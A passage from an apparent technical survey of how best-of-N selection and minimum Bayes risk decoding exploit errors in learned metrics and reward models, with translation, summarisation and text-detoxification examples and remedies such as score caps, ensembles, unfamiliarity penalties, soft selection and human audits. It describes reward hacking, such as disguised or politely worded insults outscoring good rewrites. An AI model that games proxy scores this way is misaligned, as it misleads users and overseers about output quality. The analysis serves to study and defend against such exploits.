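| BERTScore | 78.0 | 79.0 | 13% |
| chrF | 50.4 | 51.0 | 4% |
| BLEU | 23.2 | 22.7 | −3% |

The gain is largest for COMET and next largest for CometKiwi, but the two metrics share much of their design, so CometKiwi's gain is only weak confirmation of COMET's. BLEU and chrF penalise good paraphrases, so their poor results are weak evidence of worse translation. The study has no human ratings, so it cannot show which metric measures the change in quality most accurately.

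The average of the other five metrics rose from 0.02 to 0.88 standard deviations. Selecting by COMET therefore improved the translations on most of the available measures, although COMET's own score rose the most. Selecting by BLEURT worked less well by this standard. It raised the BLEURT score by 7.4 points and the COMET score by 2.0, but lowered BLEU by 1.4.

Soetedjo and colleagues argue that a larger pool of candidates gives the method more opportunities to exploit the metric. Their experiment doesn't test this, because they kept the number of candidates at 256 and varied only the number of pseudo-references. With COMET as the selection metric, the average of the other metrics rose from 0.55 to 0.83 to 0.88 as the number of pseudo-references went from 4 to 32 to 256. More pseudo-references give a steadier estimate of each candidate's average similarity without adding candidates that the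 metric could overrate. The direct evidence that more candidates can lower quality comes from experiments with reward models.

The same pattern appeared, more mildly, in summarisation. The researchers had a model write one-sentence summaries of news articles and selected among them with BERTScore, which rose by 1.9 points. Two measures of word overlap rose by about 0.7, and a third, which counts shared pairs of words, fell by 0.1. One of the summaries selected by BERTScore reads well but makes a claim the article doesn't support. The article reports that a football win kept Grimsby third in the table, but the summary calls the win "their third National League win of the season".

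### Removing noise from the similarity table

The remedy that Soetedjo and colleagues propose works on the full table of similarities, with one row per candidate and one column per pseudo-reference. Singular value decomposition rewrites such a table, M, as a sum of simple patterns, of which the method keeps only the first k:

M ≈ σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + σₖuₖvₖᵀ

Each u holds one number per candidate, and each v holds one number per pseudo-reference. Multiplying a u by its v forms a pattern, and σ gives its strength. The researchers keep the strongest one to three patterns, treat the rest as noise, and average each row as before. With COMET, the strongest pattern accounts for 76.5 percent of the variation in the table, compared with 48.4 percent with BLEU.

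For translations into German, the method helped most when BLEURT was used to select. Keeping one pattern lowered the BLEURT score from 61.1 to 60.1 and raised the average of the other metrics by 0.21 standard deviations. By that average, 327 translations improved, 235 got worse and 1,475 stayed the same. BLEU rose from 21.8 to 22.3, still below the 23.2 without selection. For translations into English, the gains were largest when BERTScore was used to select, at up to 0.36 standard deviations.

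Other results were weaker. With COMET as the selector and 256 pseudo-references, the largest gain in the average of the other metrics was 0.08 for translations into English, which was statistically significant, and 0.03 for translations into German, which was not. With BLEU as the selector for English-to-German translation, the method lowered the average at every setting. In summarisation, it gave small gains when the selector was BERTScore or one measure of word overlap, given enough pseudo-references, and made results worse with the other two selectors. These figures do not support the paper's claim that the method consistently solves the overfitting problem.

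Discarding weak patterns should help with errors that vary from one pseudo-reference to the next, but the method is badly suited to removing errors that the metric makes in every comparison. If a metric does not penalize a wrong year, the candidate's similarity is too high against every pseudo-reference. That undeserved similarity is likely to end up in the strongest pattern, which the method keeps.

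### Wrong dates and misspelled names

Amrhein and Sennrich found that selecting by a learned metric can pick translations with wrong numbers or names. They trained models to translate between German and English and selected among 100 samples per sentence, using either COMET or an older metric. For a German sentence about a musician called Green, who left a band in 1970, the translation selected with COMET was "Three years after the creation, Green left the band in 1980." Another translation selected with COMET misspelled the name of the Algerian president, Tebboune, as "Tebboene". In such cases, most of the samples had the right number or name, so the pool contained the information needed to avoid the error.

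They then checked the full test sets. The second column below gives the percentage of numbers that were wrong, after a manual check removed false alarms such as "15" written as "fifteen". The name columns show how well people's names matched those in a human translation, scored out of 100. A second human translation scored 73.7 into English and 77.7 into German.

| Selected by | Wrong numbers | Names, into English | Names, into German |
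|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 4.4% | 65.1 | 62.5 |
| chrF++ | 4.6% | 67.6 | 62.4 |
| COMET, 2020 version | 7.2% | 65.3 | 54.2 |
| COMET, 2021 version | 16.6% | 58.2 | 53.3 |

Beam search matched both numbers and names better than any of these methods. Part of its advantage comes from the samples the other methods choose from, which are often worse than beam search output. But selection with BLEU and selection with COMET used the same samples, so the difference between their results comes from the metric. Selecting with the newer version of COMET led to more than twice as many number errors as selecting with the older one, although the newer version was trained on more detailed human judgements.

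To find the cause, Amrhein and Sennrich took correct human translations, altered one thing in each and measured how far the average COMET score fell. Altering a number lowered the score by 0.04 and altering a name by 0.07, while similar changes to an ordinary noun lowered it by 0.23. Replacing a single digit in a German translation lowered it by only 0.011. Two correct human translations of the same sentence typically differed in score by 0.11, ten times as much, so a slightly better-scoring choice of words could easily outweigh a wrong date.

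A standard test had missed this problem because it compared translations that differed only in their numbers. In that test, part of an official evaluation in 2021, COMET mostly preferred the correct translation to one with swapped numbers. In a pool of real candidates, the translation with the wrong number also differs from the others in many other ways, and those differences can decide the ranking. Sentence encoders can likewise detect one small change but still rank a varied set of rewrites badly.

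Retraining COMET helped only partly. The researchers added about 61,000 examples with altered numbers or names to the training data and lowered their ratings. With the largest reduction in ratings, the retrained metric selected fewer errors but still did worse than BLEU or chrF++ in six of eight comparisons. Its correlation with human rankings of whole translation systems changed by no more than 0.006 on average, so a test that only ranks systems would have barely shown either the weakness or the improvement.

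These results concern two old versions of COMET, one language pair and fairly small translation models. The 2026 study contains a more recent example, a German sentence about the broadcasters ServusTV and ORF. Selecting by COMET produced the translation "Neither TV nor ARF do that." CometKiwi scored this 60.6 and a version with the right names 85.1, so at least one newer metric penalized the error heavily. COMET also scored the correct version higher when the reference was a human translation, which suggests that the pseudo-references contributed to the mistake. This single example shows that the problem persisted after the original experiments, but not how often newer metrics select wrong numbers and names.

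### What carries over to the product score

The similarity score has the most in common with these metrics because it also reduces a comparison of two texts to one learned number. A rewrite that changes a sum of money may therefore lose little similarity, as Frias's results with another encoder suggest, and its STA should not fall. The experiment with altered translations would be easy to repeat with LaBSE. A researcher would change one number, name or "not" in a good rewrite, then compare the drop in similarity with how much the similarity scores of two good rewrites usually differ.

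If one learned metric can overrate text selected with another, as human ratings of translations suggest, then a second toxicity classifier trained on the same labelled comments is a poor check on the first. The language models that judged MetaDetox and SynthDetoxM are less similar to the scores used for selection, but only human ratings can show whether they make different errors.

Detoxification has much less data for finding such errors. COMET's 2020 version was trained on roughly 640,000 rated translations, while the ratings from the 2024 detoxification competition cover 16,600 pairs. Neither LaBSE nor the toxicity classifier was trained on ratings of rewrites. COMET can fail to detect a wrong date even though it was trained to rate translations, so two models trained for other tasks probably miss at least as many kinds of error. The error rates from translation don't apply to detoxification,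 though, because a detoxifier usually keeps most of the source's wording and can often copy a date or name unchanged.

The second factor in the product makes a larger difference. Translation metrics in an ensemble all estimate the same quality, so one can offset another's error. STA and SIM estimate different qualities, and raising one often lowers the other, so neither reliably corrects the other's errors. For example, STA doesn't measure whether a date is wrong, and SIM can be high for a polite insult.

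Minimum Bayes risk decoding compares the candidates with one another, so an odd candidate tends to get a low average score, whereas the product compares each candidate only with the toxic source. A single source gives only one column of similarities, which singular value decomposition would reproduce exactly with one pattern, leaving nothing to remove. A detoxifier could compare its candidates with one another instead, but if most of them kept the insult in politer words, the consensus would keep it too.

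## What each remedy removes and what it leaves

Researchers have proposed remedies for most of these failures, but have usually tested them on chatbots or mathematics problems rather than on detoxification. Each remedy removes only some kinds of error.

### A cap on the non-toxicity score

Raising a candidate's STA from 0.97 to 0.99 increases the product of STA and SIM, though few readers would notice the difference, so a vaguer rewrite can be chosen for that gain. Dementieva and colleagues removed this reward from the 2025 competition. An output gets full marks if the classifier scores it as less toxic than the human rewrite, and zero if it scores it as more toxic than the source. A system whose output already scores as less toxic than the human rewrite gains nothing by cutting more content to lower its toxicity score.

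The cap also protects good text from the classifier's mistakes. The J score of the Hindi human rewrites, which the classifier had penalised heavily in 2024, rose from 0.298 that year to 0.841 in 2025, and no team beat the human rewrites in any of the 15 languages. Retraining the classifier also contributed to these results, as did mixing similarity to the human rewrite into SIM, which raises a human rewrite's score because it is compared with itself.

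However, the cap is only as strict as the classifier's score for the human rewrite. If the classifier wrongly gives a clean human rewrite a toxicity of 0.63, an output at 0.60 gets full marks even if it is openly rude. An exact copy is no more toxic than its source, so it does not score zero. This helps explain how copying still earned an average J of 0.475.

A deployed system has no human rewrite to compare with, so it needs a fixed threshold τ:

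choose the y in C(x) that maximises min(STA(y), τ) × SIM(x, y)

If STA is capped at τ = 0.90, candidates with STAs of 0.92 and 0.99 tie on non-toxicity, and the one more similar to the source wins. The winner is usually the smaller edit, which may still be an insult in politer words. The cap therefore removes errors caused by small differences in STA but gives errors in similarity more influence.

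One threshold won't suit every language. In 2024, the Hindi human rewrites had an average STA of 0.367, so at least 59 percent of them must have scored below 0.90. A threshold low enough for most of them to pass might also have let through openly toxic text.

A robotics experiment shows a more basic limit of thresholds. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a model proposed up to 75 short movements for a simulated robot arm. A second simulation, with deliberate errors, scored the movements for safety and progress. One selection rule discarded every movement that looked unsafe and chose the remaining one with the most progress, much as a detoxifier might apply a toxicity threshold and then rank by similarity. On the same recorded decisions, this rule chose an actually unsafe movement 95 times with 5 candidates and 161 times with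 75.

The rule does nothing when no candidate looks safe, which should happen less often in a larger pool, so some of the increase may come from acting more often. But all of these unsafe movements had passed the filter, so no rule based only on the same predictions could have excluded them.

### Several scorers instead of one

If one classifier overrates a misspelled insult, another may catch it. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and combined their scores in three ways:

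mean = (1/k) Σ Rᵢ

worst case = min Rᵢ

uncertainty-weighted = mean − λ × variance

Rᵢ is one model's score, k is the number of models, and λ sets the penalty for disagreement. The last two formulas lower the score of a response that only some of the models rate highly. Coste and colleagues selected among up to 12,500 responses per prompt and used a larger reward model to measure true quality. When they flipped a quarter of the training labels, quality eventually fell if they selected by the mean, but not if they used either of the other two formulas. Ensembles improved final quality over single models by up to about 30 percent with clean labels and 75 percent with noisy ones. The larger model had also produced the training labels, so the test could not include the habits of human raters.

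Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human labels in *Helping or Herding?* and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed and made five reward models from each. All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but two built on different pretrained models disagreed about the best of 16 outputs more than half the time. A larger judge model preferred summaries selected by a single reward model to ordinary ones in 85.3 percent of comparisons. This rose to 87.3 percent for an ensemble of reward models built on one pretrained model and to 90 percent for an ensemble built on all five.

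The ensemble didn't correct errors that all its members made. After reinforcement learning against it, about half of a chatbot's answers contained lists, compared with about 8 percent in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that training had moved the outputs far from the text the reward models had learned from, where all of them could be wrong in the same direction. Using different model families doesn't necessarily solve this. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes training against the average of four evaluators, from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. Accuracy on school mathematics improved at first, then fell while the average score kept rising.

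Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the formula behind this limit. If k judges have errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their mean error is

σ² × (1/k + ρ(k − 1)/k)

As judges are added, the variance of their average error falls towards ρσ², where σ² is the variance of each judge's error and ρ is the correlation between the judges' errors. In tests with real models, four judges were worth only about 1.5 independent ones. If the judges have equal variances, this implies a correlation of about 0.56, and at that correlation even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 1.8 independent ones.

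In another test, Afrin and Shihab used five judges to choose among 32 attempts by a small model at each of 120 mathematics problems. Choosing by the judges' average score gave a correct answer for 10 percent of the problems, although about 37 percent had at least one correct attempt. Five other rules, including taking the minimum score and penalising disagreement, gave between 7.5 and 10.8 percent, and none differed reliably from the average.

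Agreement among judges doesn't show that they are right. Afrin and Shihab prove that we can't tell from the scores alone whether a candidate is 0.2 better or every judge has overrated it by 0.2. An ensemble therefore helps a detoxifier most when its judges fail for different reasons. A classifier that reads individual characters might recognise a disguised swear word that XLM-R misses, but two classifiers trained on the TextDetox labels would probably both miss a polite insult.

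### A penalty for unfamiliar candidates

Scores are often least reliable on unusual text, so a system can subtract a penalty from candidates unlike those it normally sees. Yu and colleagues call their version of this idea "caution". They take the list of numbers that a reward model computes in one of its inner layers and train a second, usually smaller, network to predict it. The training data are ordinary responses from the generator and need no quality labels. The second network predicts the list well for familiar kinds of text and badly for unusual ones, and its error becomes the penalty:

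adjusted score = r(x, y) − λ × ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖²

Here r is the reward model's score, T is the list from its inner layer, P is the prediction, and λ sets the penalty's strength. The system keeps the response with the highest adjusted score. Yu and colleagues trained the predictor only on responses to GSM8K's school mathematics problems and tested it on two harder sets as well. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the best number of candidates and at 512 candidates.

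| Selected by | GSM8K, best | GSM8K, 512 | MATH-500, best | MATH-500, 512 | BigBench-Hard, best | BigBench-Hard, 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |

The combined score removed most of the decline on GSM8K, although accuracy at 512 candidates was still 1.5 points below its peak. On the two harder sets, the system did better when it ignored the reward model and used the penalty alone, which picks the most familiar response.

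One of their examples suggests why familiarity was so informative. For a problem about laundry, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. That answer also ignored the required format. Wrong answers may have looked unusual partly because they broke a formatting rule, and detoxification has no equivalent rule.

The penalty worked less well with a full-sized predictor than with a lightweight one, giving 80.2 percent accuracy at 512 candidates against 82.2 percent. The full-sized predictor learned the reward model's features more accurately, but it gave the lower result because it also predicted the features of unusual responses well. The penalty adds only about one more evaluation of each candidate.

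A detoxifier could apply the same method to an inner layer of its toxicity classifier. The penalty would probably lower the scores of disguised swear words and sentences that mix languages. It would probably do less against polite insults, because they are fluent, and if the generator writes one in every hundred attempts, the predictor will have trained on many of them. The penalty could also lower the score of a good rewrite in a dialect that the generator rarely uses.

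### Weaker selection

A developer can give the scores less influence over the choice instead of correcting them. The simplest way is to generate fewer candidates. This also saves computing time, and it loses little if the generator often writes acceptable rewrites.

Another option is soft best-of-n, which chooses a candidate at random with weights e^(λS). A large λ gives ordinary best-of-n. Anyone who reuses published settings should check how the paper defines the parameter, because *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), which proposed the method, defines λ the other way round, so that values near 0 give best-of-n. In the notation of *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025), a large negative value returns the worst candidate.

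An intermediate setting often works best. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) derives one for a simplified model, and Khalaf and colleagues tune theirs on trusted ratings. Khattar and colleagues compared soft selection with ordinary best-of-n in robot experiments with 75 candidates. With two kinds of simulator error, soft selection at its best settings raised the share of tasks completed safely from 48.7 to 53.0 percent and from 47.8 to 52.2 percent. With a third kind, it raised the share only from 44.5 to 45.8 percent. Taking the model's first proposal without any selection gave 43.8 percent. No single setting was best in every case.

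Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse what a developer gives up by changing the number of candidates. They prove that the gap in true quality between best-of-N and an ideal system is at most about

R × C × log(R/ε) / N + √(N × ε²)

R is the highest possible reward, and ε² is the scorer's average squared error on the generator's ordinary outputs. C measures how much the ideal system's distribution of outputs differs from the generator's. If the ideal system chose evenly from the better half of the generator's outputs, C would be 2. Quadrupling N divides the first term by four but doubles the second. A generator that produces many good rewrites has a small C, so it needs few candidates, and extra ones mostly add risk.

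An alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, lets the developer set the number of candidates and the strength of selection separately. It draws N candidates and finds a cut-off c for which the average of max(0, (r − c)/β) is 1, where r is a candidate's score and β is a setting the developer chooses. It then goes through candidates in random order and accepts each with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds c. If it accepts none, it returns one more random candidate.

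If the cut-off is estimated accurately and there are enough candidates, no output becomes more than M = (R − c)/β times as likely as it was under the generator, however large N is. If M is 10, an exploit that makes up 1 percent of the generator's outputs can't exceed about 10 percent of the final ones. Ordinary best-of-180 could raise it to 84 percent, but best-of-10 would also keep it below 10 percent. A detoxifier can therefore get much of the benefit by drawing fewer candidates.

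Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on mathematics and chemistry questions, using up to 8,192 responses from the small model Phi-3-Mini and four reward models. With the weakest reward model on GSM8K, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6 percent relative to a single response, while their method raised it by 0.9 percent. With the largest reward model, best-of-N did slightly better, with a gain of 13.1 percent compared with 12.4 percent. Their method had the higher average in 8 of 12 comparisons, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also favours their method, because they used the best β for it but did not tune N for best-of-N. Yu and colleagues call Huang's method too conservative, because it also disfavours unusual responses that really are better.

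### Checks for meaning, language and fluency

LaBSE similarity can miss a wrong number or a foreign word, so a developer might add separate tests for them. One option is an entailment model, which judges whether one text follows from another. The rewrite has added nothing false if the source entails it, and has lost nothing if it also entails the source.

A check that only tests whether the source entails the rewrite favours rewrites that say less. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a summariser against entailment models that were about 90 percent accurate on their own test data. The summaries quickly became shorter and contained fewer numbers, since a vague summary has less in it that can be wrong. Averaging an ensemble of these models didn't help, because every one of them rewarded this. Although a reranker can't train its generator to be vague, it can still pick the vaguest candidate in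 the pool.

Requiring entailment in both directions closes this loophole but creates a worse problem. Suppose the source is "The idiots at the depot lost 40 of our damn boxes." A good rewrite is "The people at the depot lost 40 of our boxes," but a strict two-way check would reject it because it doesn't entail the source's claim about the workers' intelligence. The check is much more likely to accept "The less gifted people at the depot lost 40 of our boxes," which keeps the insult in politer words. The developer could require the rewrite to entail only the inoffensive part of the source, but identifying that part is most of the detoxification task.

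Some useful checks need no learned model. A program can reject a rewrite that omits a number from the source or contains characters from a script the source doesn't use. The script check would catch Chinese characters in a German rewrite. The number check would also reject some good text, such as a rewrite that turns "15" into "fifteen". A foreign word in the same script is harder to catch, because language identification is less reliable on one word than on a whole sentence.

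Fluency is even harder to judge. Dementieva and colleagues trained two language models on 12,279 rated pairs to judge fluency, but raters had marked the output as less fluent than the source in only 984 of them, and both models ended up classifying everything as fluent. The competition's new fluency measure, XCOMET-lite, compares the output with a human rewrite, so a deployed system can't use it in that form.

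Every learned check is another proxy score, and a larger pool of candidates is more likely to contain a bad one that passes it. Checks also reject good text. If each of four checks wrongly rejects 5 percent of good rewrites, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they reject about 19 percent.

### Independent readers and the option of no output

All the remedies so far depend on automatic scores, so someone still has to check whether the selected rewrites are good. The judge's errors should differ from the selector's. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their systems with a large reward model trained on the same preference data as the selectors, and with PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those data. Evaluation with PaLM 2 revealed more reward hacking after reinforcement learning, so the large reward model had made the results look better than they were.

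A judge from another model family may still be unreliable. Afrin and Shihab compared two judges from different families, neither used for selection. The judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one judge must have been unreliable on the latter. Deciding whether a rewrite is polite and faithful is closer to an open-ended task, so a detoxifier's developer also needs human readers.

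The readers should see the winners, since exploits may be rare among random candidates. Drawing the winners at random is better than picking those on which automatic judges disagree, which would miss errors that all the judges share. If readers find no failures in 300 random winners, the developer can be about 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 1 percent. The developer has to repeat the audit after changing the generator, the scores or the number of candidates.

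The readers should judge whether the rewrite itself is offensive. The 2024 raters instead judged whether it was less offensive than the source. The readers should also answer a separate question about whether the rewrite keeps the source's meaning.

A developer can also let the reranker return nothing when every candidate is bad, but this leaves some posts for a moderator or the writer to revise. This may happen often on forums like the one the Japanese data came from, where most of the sentences had no clean equivalent.

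An independent checker works much better when the system picks each winner from fewer candidates. Suppose again that 1 percent of candidates are exploits that outscore every good rewrite. The checker examines each winner, catches 80 percent of the exploits and wrongly rejects 5 percent of good rewrites. With 15 candidates per source, the system publishes an exploit for 2.8 percent of sources and nothing for about 15 percent. With 180 candidates, it publishes nothing for 68 percent of sources, and more than half of the rewrites it does publish are exploits.

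If the developer tries the next-best candidate whenever the checker rejects a winner, the checker becomes part of the search, and the search selects for the checker's mistakes. If the checker misses each exploit independently, retrying raises the share of sources with a published exploit from 17 to 30 percent with 180 candidates, but only from 2.8 to 3.0 percent with 15.

### All six remedies on one pool

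The following candidates for the sentence about the depot show how the remedies interact. The scores are invented to make a difficult pool, in which the good rewrite has the lowest product.

| Candidate | Text | STA | SIM | STA × SIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised insult | "The id1ots at the depot lost 40 of our d4mn boxes." | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.912 |
| Polite insult | "The less gifted people at the depot lost 40 of our boxes." | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.873 |
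| Mixed language | "The people at the depot lost 40 of our Kisten." | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.844 |
| Wrong number | "The people at the depot lost 400 of our boxes." | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.835 |
| Vague rewrite | "Some of our boxes went missing at the depot." | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.832 |
| Good rewrite | "The people at the depot lost 40 of our boxes." | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.827 |

The cap counts any STA of at least 0.90 as 1. The ensemble adds a second classifier, assumed to give the disguised insult an STA of 0.10 and to agree with the first on everything else. The unfamiliarity penalty subtracts 0.15 from the scores of the disguised insult and the mixed-language sentence. The last column applies a number check, a language check and a test of whether the source entails the candidate, all assumed to work perfectly.

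| Candidate | Cap | Two classifiers, averaged | Unfamiliarity penalty | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised insult | 0.950 | 0.504 | 0.762 | Passes |
| Polite insult | 0.900 | 0.873 | 0.873 | Passes |
| Mixed language | 0.870 | 0.844 | 0.694 | Fails |
| Wrong number | 0.870 | 0.835 | 0.835 | Fails |
| Vague rewrite | 0.840 | 0.832 | 0.832 | Fails |
| Good rewrite | 0.880 | 0.827 | 0.827 | Passes |

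The cap moves the good rewrite from sixth place to third, because the three candidates it overtakes had ranked above it only because of slightly higher STAs. The disguised insult still ranks first, and it also ranks first after the checks, since it keeps the number, the language and the meaning. The second classifier and the unfamiliarity penalty each move it out of first place, but the polite insult then ranks first.

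Soft selection can't make the good rewrite a likely choice from this pool. With λ at 20, it returns the disguised insult 43 percent of the time and the good rewrite 8 percent. Even a random choice would return the good rewrite only one time in six. Weaker selection helps when bad candidates are rare, but here five of the six are bad.

With the cap, the second classifier, the penalty and the checks all in use, only the polite insult and the good rewrite remain, and the polite insult wins by 0.90 to 0.88. A reader who judges the insult on its own would probably reject it, and the system could then return nothing or submit the good rewrite for a separate check. If readers audit only a sample of winners, the system may still publish this insult, but readers can estimate from the sample how often such insults win.
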